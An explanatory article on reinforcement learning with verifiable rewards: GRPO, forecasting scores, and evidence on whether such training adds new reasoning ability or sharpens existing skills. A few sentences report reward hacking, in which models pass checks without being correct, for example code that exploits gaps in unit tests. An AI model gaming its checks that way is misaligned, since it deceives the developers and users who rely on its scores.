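# Whether domains with fast, checkable feedback let AI systems improve their own reasoning

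## How a model learns from answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a task several times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers have used RLVR mainly on large language models, which produce text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and mainly for mathematics and programming. The method has drawn wider interest because nobody has to show the model how to reason, so a model trained on its own scored attempts might keep improving with little human help.

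The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a plain checking function. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason from rule-based scores alone, without human-written examples of reasoning.

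Mathematics and code suit this method unusually well, but it is much less clear how far the gains extend beyond them. Forecasting is a good test of this because its answers are objective but arrive late and depend partly on luck.

### Speed, noise, richness and coverage

Four properties of feedback matter for learning. Speed is the time between an attempt and its score. Noise is the gap between the score and the real quality of the attempt, caused by luck or a faulty check. Richness is how much the learner can learn from one result, and coverage is the range of tasks that have such feedback.

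The table places four tasks on these scales. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and compares its output with the expected output.

| Task | Speed | Noise | Richness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Usually seconds to minutes | Almost none, provided the formal statement matches the intended theorem | Pass or fail, plus the place of the error | Mathematics that someone has put into formal language |
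| Code with unit tests | Seconds to hours | Low with thorough tests; weak tests let wrong code through | One result per test | Software whose correct behaviour someone can specify |
| 30-day forecast | Up to a month | High on any single question, since a good forecast can lose | At most one yes or no per question | Any event with a date and an agreed way to settle it |
| Business strategy | Years | Very high: rivals, markets and luck all move the result | Many figures, few of them traceable to the strategy | Most large decisions resemble it, but it has no agreed check |

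Slow checks can hold training back even when they are sound. DeepSeek's researchers reported in January 2025 that they had done little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long, and that R1 had improved little on its predecessor in that area. They proposed to work around this engineering limit by running evaluations in the background. The delay is harder to work around when a check depends on an event a month away.

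The noise in a check depends on who or what does the checking. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because a model in training tends to find answers that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. Fixed rules are harder to exploit, but it can still happen. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), RLVR removes reward-model error and can fail in only one way, when a solution passes the check without being correct, such as code that exploits gaps in the tests. This is a large exception because a test suite covers only some of a program's possible inputs.

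The richness of feedback can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 25% success rate the average is about 0.81 bits, and at 1% it is about 0.08, because an expected failure provides almost no information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, where each token supplies up to 16 bits early on and perhaps 3 later. A reasoning attempt may run to 10,000 tokens, and a long software task to a million, before it yields at most one bit. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that a model needs much more compute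 to write those tokens than to read the same number in pre-training.

These figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and they don't measure how useful the information is. Learning whether a proof works helps a model more than learning the exact wording of a hasty online comment. So the comparison is better at explaining why RLVR takes so much compute than at predicting how much RLVR can achieve.

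*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with a database to consult, and games as domains where answers can be checked. People use reasoning for much more than these. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei names five helpful properties: agreement on what a good solution is, fast checks, the ability to run many checks at once, low noise, and a graded score instead of pass or fail. Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. But, as Wei also notes, a benchmark that was hard to check would never have become popular, so that record contains few cases that could have counted against the law.

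### When people learn from experience

Psychologists have studied a version of this problem in human experts. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made remarkably good snap decisions. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues about what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

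A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker is regular in Kahneman and Klein's sense because a skilled player can learn to recognise favourable bets, though any one of them may lose. Burning buildings are regular too, because they usually give some sign before they collapse. The future price of a single share is not, because if public information predicted it, the price would already have moved. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same class, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. More feedback would not have helped those experts if there was nothing regular to learn.

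Feedback can also be quick, clear and wrong. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue but did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted. A model trained against a carelessly written test suite gets similarly misleading feedback.

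Kahneman and Klein also warn that experts are often good at some parts of their job and poor at others that look similar, a pattern they call fractionated expertise. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will prosper but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Such people get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", and the confidence they gain from the first kind carries over to the second.

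How much of this applies to machines is uncertain. They surely need regularity too, since no learner can find a pattern that isn't there. The need for practice may be less of a limit, because a model can train on tens of thousands of past questions, while a person lives through a few thousand forecasts at best. Simple formulas already do well where cues are weak, because they use the cues consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, comparing clinicians' judgments with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the remaining 65. The rules were still often wrong, so the result is a reason to expect an edge over human judges but not high accuracy.

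### From a score to a changed model

RLVR needs a method to turn scores into changes in the model. The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, often as large as the model, to estimate how well an attempt is likely to go. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each attempt's score with the scores of other attempts at the same problem.

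Take a competition problem with a known numerical answer. The model writes 8 attempts, each with its own chain of reasoning, and some randomness in the choice of tokens makes them differ. A short program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose 2 of the 8 are right. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.433. GRPO gives every attempt an "advantage":

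advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The scores of the two correct and six wrong attempts sum to zero. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. To keep the change small, a clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by shifting the probabilities, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model. The process then repeats with new problems. In DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts in all.

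(The 0.433 comes from dividing by the number of attempts when computing the spread, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by one fewer, another common convention, would give advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.)

In the basic version, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces useless steps in a correct solution and makes sound steps in a failed attempt less likely. The method relies on these errors averaging out over very many attempts. It also doesn't check the reasoning directly, so a lucky guess and a careful derivation get the same reward if they end in the same number.

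If all 8 attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, and *OR Else* (2026) explains that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The model learns nothing from that problem, or from one where all 8 attempts succeed. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) points out that most attempts at hard problems score 0, which leaves little to compare. The choice of problems therefore matters about as much as the checker does.

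Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because the rewards vary little on those problems, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. With 1 success in 8 attempts, the correct attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, while with 4 in 8, each correct attempt gets +1. This may be useful when a rare success deserves attention, but when a model is learning to state probabilities, the division can distort them.

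### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so forecasts need a different kind of score. They are usually graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. One who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

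The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest only when q equals p, because the second term does not depend on q. The logarithmic score is also proper, and Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, name these two as the common choices for yes-or-no events.

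A proper scoring rule favors honest forecasts on average but not on every question, which is why forecasting scores are noisy. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model forecasts 70% in one attempt and 95% in another. Seven times out of ten, the event happens and the overconfident forecast gets the better score, 0.0025 against 0.09 (lower is better). Training on that question alone would then push the model the wrong way, whereas a proof checker never rewards the worse proof like this. Over many such questions, the 70% forecast does better, averaging 0.21 against about 0.27. A forecaster's scores therefore mean little until it has answered many questions, preferably unrelated ones.

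A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events it puts at 70% should happen. Expected calibration error (ECE) is a common measure of how far a forecaster is from this. An analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability, finds the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfect score is zero, though the result depends somewhat on where the analyst draws the group boundaries.

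A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and useless. Suppose 20 of 100 events happen and a forecaster says 20% every time. The 20 events that happened score 0.64 each and the other 80 score 0.04 each, for an average of 0.16. ECE is zero, yet the forecasts do not tell any event from another. A standard way of splitting the Brier score shows what is missing:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

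Calibration error here is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group (ECE uses the absolute gap). Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Statisticians call it "resolution", but in forecasting that word also means the settling of a question. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus itself, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and it depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it.

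A second forecaster sorts the same 100 events into two groups. It gives 20 of them a 70% chance, and 14 happen; it gives the other 80 a 7.5% chance, and 6 happen. Calibration error is still zero, but discrimination is 0.0625, so the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.0975. A third forecaster sorts the events identically but says 90% where the second said 70%. Its discrimination is the same, its calibration error is 0.008, its ECE is 0.04, and its Brier score is 0.1055. Although the third forecaster is overconfident, it is much more useful than the first, which had an ECE of zero. A better ECE alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to forecast, because the model may only have become more cautious. Brier scores from different sets of questions are also not comparable, because a set in which almost nothing happens has low uncertainty, which makes low scores easier to get.

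Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by training and testing models on resolved questions, whose outcomes are already known. The risk is leakage, in which the model has access to the outcome it is supposed to predict. Xu and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The evidence given to the model may contain information from after the forecast date, such as a later update to an article. Or the model may have learned the outcome during pre-training, if the event came before its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. In both cases, the model can score well by reading or remembering the outcome, and its score can look exactly like that of a skilled forecaster.

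### The bootstrapping argument

The idea that a model could improve its own reasoning by learning from answers that have been checked and found correct depends on four premises, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

1. Checking is cheaper than producing. A sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check. Wei's essay gives cases where the advantage disappears, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and cases where it reverses: anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, and finding out whether it is healthy takes years. Preparation can shift the balance. With an answer key, checking a competition problem is trivial, but somebody had to write the key, and a system that depends on a steady supply of human-written keys is only partly improving itself. In forecasting the world writes the key at no charge, and delivers it late.

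2. Training on checked successes improves the model. GRPO makes successful attempts more frequent almost by construction. The harder claim is that this amounts to better reasoning, and not to a habit of exploiting the checker or to more reliable use of methods the base model (the model before this training) already had. Researchers test the last possibility by giving the base model many tries at each problem, a measure called pass@k. *DeepSeek-R1* itself leans some way towards it: pre-trained models, on its account, already hold substantial potential for reasoning, and what unlocks it is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power.

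3. The improved model reaches problems that give new signal. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of at least one success in 8 attempts, so it usually learns nothing from it. Raise its success rate to 10% and the chance is 57%. Progress on easier problems can in this way bring harder ones within reach. But the same progress uses up the easy ones, which stop teaching anything once every attempt succeeds. The loop continues only while somebody, or the system itself, keeps supplying problems of the right difficulty, along with a way to check them.

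4. The gains spread beyond the checked domain. Without this, the first three premises yield a superb specialist. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay suspects that they do. It recalls that DeepMind's game-playing agents became superhuman at single games while training on one Atari game usually hindered learning another, and it conjectures that reinforcement learning gives language models depth in the trained subjects and little breadth elsewhere. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes, likewise traces the "jagged" frontier of language models, strong at some tasks and oddly weak at others, to differences in how verifiable tasks are. Fractionated expertise is the human counterpart. Against this, the game agents started with no knowledge of anything else, whereas a language model starts from pre-training on nearly every subject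 people write about. If what it picks up from mathematics is a general habit, such as going back over a doubtful step, that habit could help with a legal argument as well. If it picks up tricks for competition algebra, it will not. The way to tell is to train on one domain, test on a distant one, and compare the result with the same base model before training.

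## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: does training on checked answers add reasoning ability?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that learned to reason from rule-based scores alone, was described in a preprint in January 2025 and in a revised *Nature* paper that September. Its score on a hard mathematics test rose so much during training that many people took it as evidence that a model can teach itself new ways of reasoning. Critics replied that such training only makes models more reliable at what they could already do. If the critics are right, a model that improves itself this way will stop improving once it reaches the limits of its original abilities.

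The basic idea is older than R1-Zero. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. A model wrote out its reasoning on questions with known answers, and the researchers trained it on the attempts that ended correctly, then repeated the process. When the model failed a question, they showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led there. STaR trained the model only on successes, while GRPO also makes failed attempts less likely.

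### The R1-Zero experiment

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. Developers usually train such a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers skipped that step because they suspected human examples would narrow the kinds of reasoning the model tried.

The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. Accuracy was judged using an answer key or test cases, and the model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning and its answer inside separate tags.

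The model made about 5.3 million attempts in 10,400 training steps. DeepSeek tracked its progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students with 30 problems across two papers. Accuracy in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%, both well above the average human contestant's score. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the first preprint gave a single-attempt score of 71.0%. DeepSeek's finished product, R1, also learned from edited examples and human preferences but scored only slightly higher, at 79.8%, so nearly all of the gain on this test came without worked solutions.

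The model's attempts also grew longer, eventually reaching thousands of tokens. Without being programmed to, it began to check earlier steps and try alternative methods, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. But longer attempts are only weak evidence of better reasoning. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped, so part of the growth came from the higher limit. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also identifies a bias in GRPO that can make incorrect answers progressively longer.

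Only this stage of training lacked worked solutions. V3-Base had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned indirectly from other AI systems. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges this, and its explanation is already close to the critics' argument: this earlier training lets the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning can then identify and strengthen.

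Researchers mostly accept the high scores but disagree about where that performance comes from. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) quotes an outside researcher who thought it "fairly clear" that pure reinforcement learning can reach very high performance.

### Allowing more than one attempt

Researchers study this question with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to the share of problems the model can solve at all.

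In a hypothetical test of ten problems, a base model has a 20% chance of solving each of six problems in any one attempt, and a 2% chance of solving each of the other four. After training, it has an 80% chance on each of the six and no chance on the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8% | 48.0% |
| 10 | 60.9% | 60.0% |
| 256 | 99.8% | 60.0% |

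With one attempt, the trained model is almost four times as accurate as the base model. The base model overtakes it at the tenth attempt and will probably solve every problem with 256 attempts. Training made the model much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve four of the problems.

Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually make a larger number, n, and count the correct ones, c. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of k attempts would include at least one correct one:

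pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of four attempts is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Pass@k cannot show that a solution is entirely absent from a model, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small. It is more useful to ask whether the base model finds a solution within a practical number of attempts. Some successes at large k may also be accidents, although models don't guess at random. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a person picking numbers at random would solve about 23% of the problems with 256 tries per problem and 64% with 1,024. Passing a set of programming tests by accident is much harder.

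### The case for sharpening

The main challenge came in April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave base models and their RLVR-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on tests ranging from school word problems to AIME 2024. The researchers ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics problems with images.

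The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Two trained models known for strong AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but also lost their lead as the number of attempts increased.

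On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On part of a programming test, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model hadn't solved.

Yue and colleagues also checked for lucky answers by reading the reasoning behind rare successes. On the school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems they examined, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge. The samples are small, especially for AIME, but they suggest that many of the base model's successes came from sound reasoning.

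In a separate experiment, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and followed its progress. The figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
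| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@256 fell as accuracy rose. But after step 150, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems and by only 3 on new ones, which suggests that the model was increasingly memorizing. By step 450, it had gone through its training set about 29 times, compared with 1.6 times for R1-Zero. Heavy reuse of a small set of problems may therefore partly explain the drop in pass@256.

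The paper's summary also overstates how consistently base models outperform trained ones. In its comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, all six trained models slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, scoring 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. Such differences mean little when nearly every problem is solved, but they don't show the base model ahead. A safer conclusion is that ordinary training left coverage about the same or somewhat lower.

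A month earlier, the team that had trained several of these models had taken a different view in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), concluding that the training was "not merely reranking" but a genuine enhancement.

Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. DeepSeek had similarly found that distillation brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 72.6% on AIME 2024, while large-scale reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0%, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*. Small models can evidently learn to solve more problems, but in these cases the new methods came from another model.

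Yue and colleagues think the cause is the enormous number of texts a language model could write. A model learning Go can start with random moves and still win some games by chance, but a language model that strays far from what it learned in pre-training mostly produces nonsense. It therefore earns rewards only for solutions close to those it was already likely to write.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, examined how training changes small models' use of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Training on worked solutions brought many new heads into use, and most stayed in use. GRPO brought in few and kept replacing them, which the researchers interpreted as tuning mechanisms the models already had. Their evidence that the new heads improve reasoning is mixed. In one distilled model, switching off the supposed reasoning heads raised the AIME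 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

### Sound reasoning or lucky answers

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k overstates base models' reasoning ability because it counts right answers reached through bad reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only when both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge the chains of thought and checked its reliability by hand.

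They then compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024 when the reasoning also had to be correct.

They also offer a mathematical explanation of how rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. The average reward is then

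μ = pα + (1 − p)β

In a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantage is (α − μ) ÷ σ for correct reasoning and (β − μ) ÷ σ for faulty reasoning, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative. For example, with p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, μ is 0.26, σ is about 0.44, and the advantages are +1.46 and −0.36. Training then makes correct reasoning more common even though nobody has graded the reasoning.

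It is reasonable to assume that good reasoning succeeds more often than bad on most problems. But the argument also requires p to be above zero. It explains why sound reasoning becomes more frequent, not whether a model can find a line of reasoning it has never produced. In that respect, it is compatible with the sharpening view.

The experimental result is a more direct challenge, but it conflicts with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who found sound reasoning behind most of the base model's rare successes. Neither result is conclusive, because the two teams studied models of different sizes and one team relied on an AI judge that may have preferred the polished style of a trained model.

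Written reasoning can also be correct without having produced the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes a test for this that cuts the reasoning short at different points and measures how much the model's answer changes. In a second test, another model tries to work out the answer from the reasoning. The paper concludes that rewarding outcomes alone does not ensure that the reasoning passes either test.

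### Longer training and the "invisible leash"

In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues suggested that earlier experiments had kept to one subject and stopped before the models had explored much. Their method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer and added several measures to keep it trying varied solutions, such as periodically resetting the reference copy that GRPO uses to limit how much the model changes. They reported progress on puzzles that the starting model could barely solve.

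Four of ProRL's eight authors later helped test it more strictly. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their starting models question by question, allowing up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and up to 16,384 at some puzzles. They counted the questions each model solved at least once. The table shows four of their comparisons.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
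|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model tested. Some questions move in each direction by chance, because a model may or may not find a very rare solution. But if training had changed nothing, gains and losses should be roughly equal, and ProRL had 175 losses and only 48 gains.

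ProRL made many solutions much easier to get. On a graph-coloring puzzle, single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, although both the starting and trained models solved every puzzle when allowed 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, single-attempt accuracy rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and the trained model 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Longer training can therefore help a model solve more problems of some kinds, even when it loses more solvable problems than it gains overall.

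The totals are limited evidence for two reasons. ProRL's starting model was distilled from R1, so the comparison measures what further training adds to a model that has already learned from a stronger one. The larger starting models also solved almost every mathematics problem, which left little room for gains.

Extra training does not always cause these losses. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics dataset in two ways, by imitation of worked solutions and by DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and imitation scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, imitation scored 66.9%, the untrained model 63.2%, and DAPO about 55%.

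### Problems with no initial successes

The strongest evidence against a fixed ceiling on reasoning ability comes from researchers who found ways to train models on problems where every attempt fails. A model trained with GRPO normally learns nothing from these problems.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with partial credit. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build machines to sort robots, into a programming task with a new language and new puzzles that the model could not have seen during pre-training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed all 100 test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress.

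The researchers next rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test, but the model's attempts no longer all scored the same. After the researchers switched back to pass-or-fail rewards, the model still succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and the finished model could solve every test puzzle.

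No teacher supplied a solution, so this is a clear counterexample to the claim that RLVR can never take a model beyond what its base model can do. The base model may have had a tiny chance of success, but given its 12,800 failures, its average success rate was probably no higher than about 0.02%. The result concerns one narrow family of puzzles, with 742 similar puzzles to practice on. It also depended on richer feedback than a single pass or fail, which is easy to get in programming but not in many other tasks.

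In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues gave a model a small amount of outside help. They had the model attempt each training problem 256 times to find those it solved rarely or never. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the researchers trained the model on those solutions. They then trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times, measuring the model again before each new round.

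The tests covered five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the base model failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases. The curriculum-trained models solved the problem in 226 of these cases, and failed 38 problems that their base models had solved.

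Some of this gain came from the teacher. Each model trained on between 60 and 103 teacher-written solutions in total. The main comparison includes no model trained on those solutions without the reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Some of the scores also look odd. For one model on MATH500, the main results list 63.9% as the score for one attempt (pass@1), while the appendix gives 46.1% for one attempt and 63.9% for two. Another base model scored 0% on AIME 2024 and 15.2% on MATH500 in one attempt, yet Wen and colleagues trusted the same model to judge mathematical reasoning. The test conditions may have held it back, for example by cutting its answers short. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish answers before the cutoff.

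On long problems, it is hard to tell sharpening old skills from gaining new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes individual steps more reliable, which lets models complete long solutions. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves a 30-step problem about once in 44,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 21% of the time. The model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, even though none of the steps are new to it.

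Small controlled experiments support this view. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on puzzles that left out one arithmetic pattern and every longer pattern built from it. The model still learned to use these patterns. The base model could already write them, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them.

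In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), the effect of reinforcement learning depended on what the model had already learned. When the model had learned the component skills separately, reinforcement learning taught it combinations that the model before reinforcement learning did not match even with 512 attempts. When it had already memorized the combinations, the model before reinforcement learning matched the trained one within 32 attempts, so the training had only made known solutions more likely. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof consistent with this dependence, showing that in many settings reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability.

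### Improvement from random rewards

In a 2025 paper on "spurious rewards", Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random. A random reward does not depend on which attempts were right, so the models could not have learned any mathematics from it. The most likely explanation is that training strengthened habits the models already had, and that those habits happened to suit the tests.

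A higher score for a Qwen model therefore doesn't show that the model learned from correct answers. A convincing study needs a comparison run with random rewards and, ideally, a model from another family. This affects much of the evidence. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* notes that many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero have used Qwen2.5. Most of the models in the pass@k studies are also Qwen models or built on them, including four of the five in the curriculum study.

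The finding fits the sharpening view, since an ability that random rewards can bring out must have been there already. But sharpening cannot explain the Manufactoria result, because that model had no successful habit to strengthen. It made no progress on pass-or-fail rewards until it had first trained with partial credit. R1-Zero was trained from DeepSeek's own base model, so results for Qwen don't directly apply to it.

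Coverage also falls in models other than Qwen. In the study by Cai and colleagues, ordinary RLVR lowered the Llama model's pass@256 on all three tests, including a drop from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500.

### Small experiments and frontier-scale training

Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. In the experiment that Yue and colleagues followed step by step, a 7-billion-parameter model made about 460,000 attempts of up to 8,192 tokens. R1-Zero had nearly 100 times as many parameters, made more than ten times as many attempts, and could write up to eight times as much in each. Some academic runs are even smaller than the one Yue and colleagues followed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* describes one that took 27 hours on eight graphics processors.

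RLVR greatly improves single-attempt accuracy at both scales. For small models with ordinary pass-or-fail training, the evidence supports the view that most of this gain comes from solutions the base model could already find, and that training often loses some of the rarer ones. But the base model's abilities don't always limit what RLVR can achieve. Sun and colleagues exceeded them by using partial credit, although only on a narrow task.

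The question is still open for frontier models. None of these studies ran the obvious test, which is to compare R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3-Base over hundreds of attempts. A stronger base model occasionally solves more of the hard problems, so it has more successes to learn from, and longer training on more varied problems should reduce memorization. AI systems have since proved theorems that no person had proved, as the next section discusses, and a base model seems very unlikely to have found those proofs in a few hundred tries. But such systems often add search, computer-checked proofs or human guidance to the training, so their success doesn't show what RLVR contributed.

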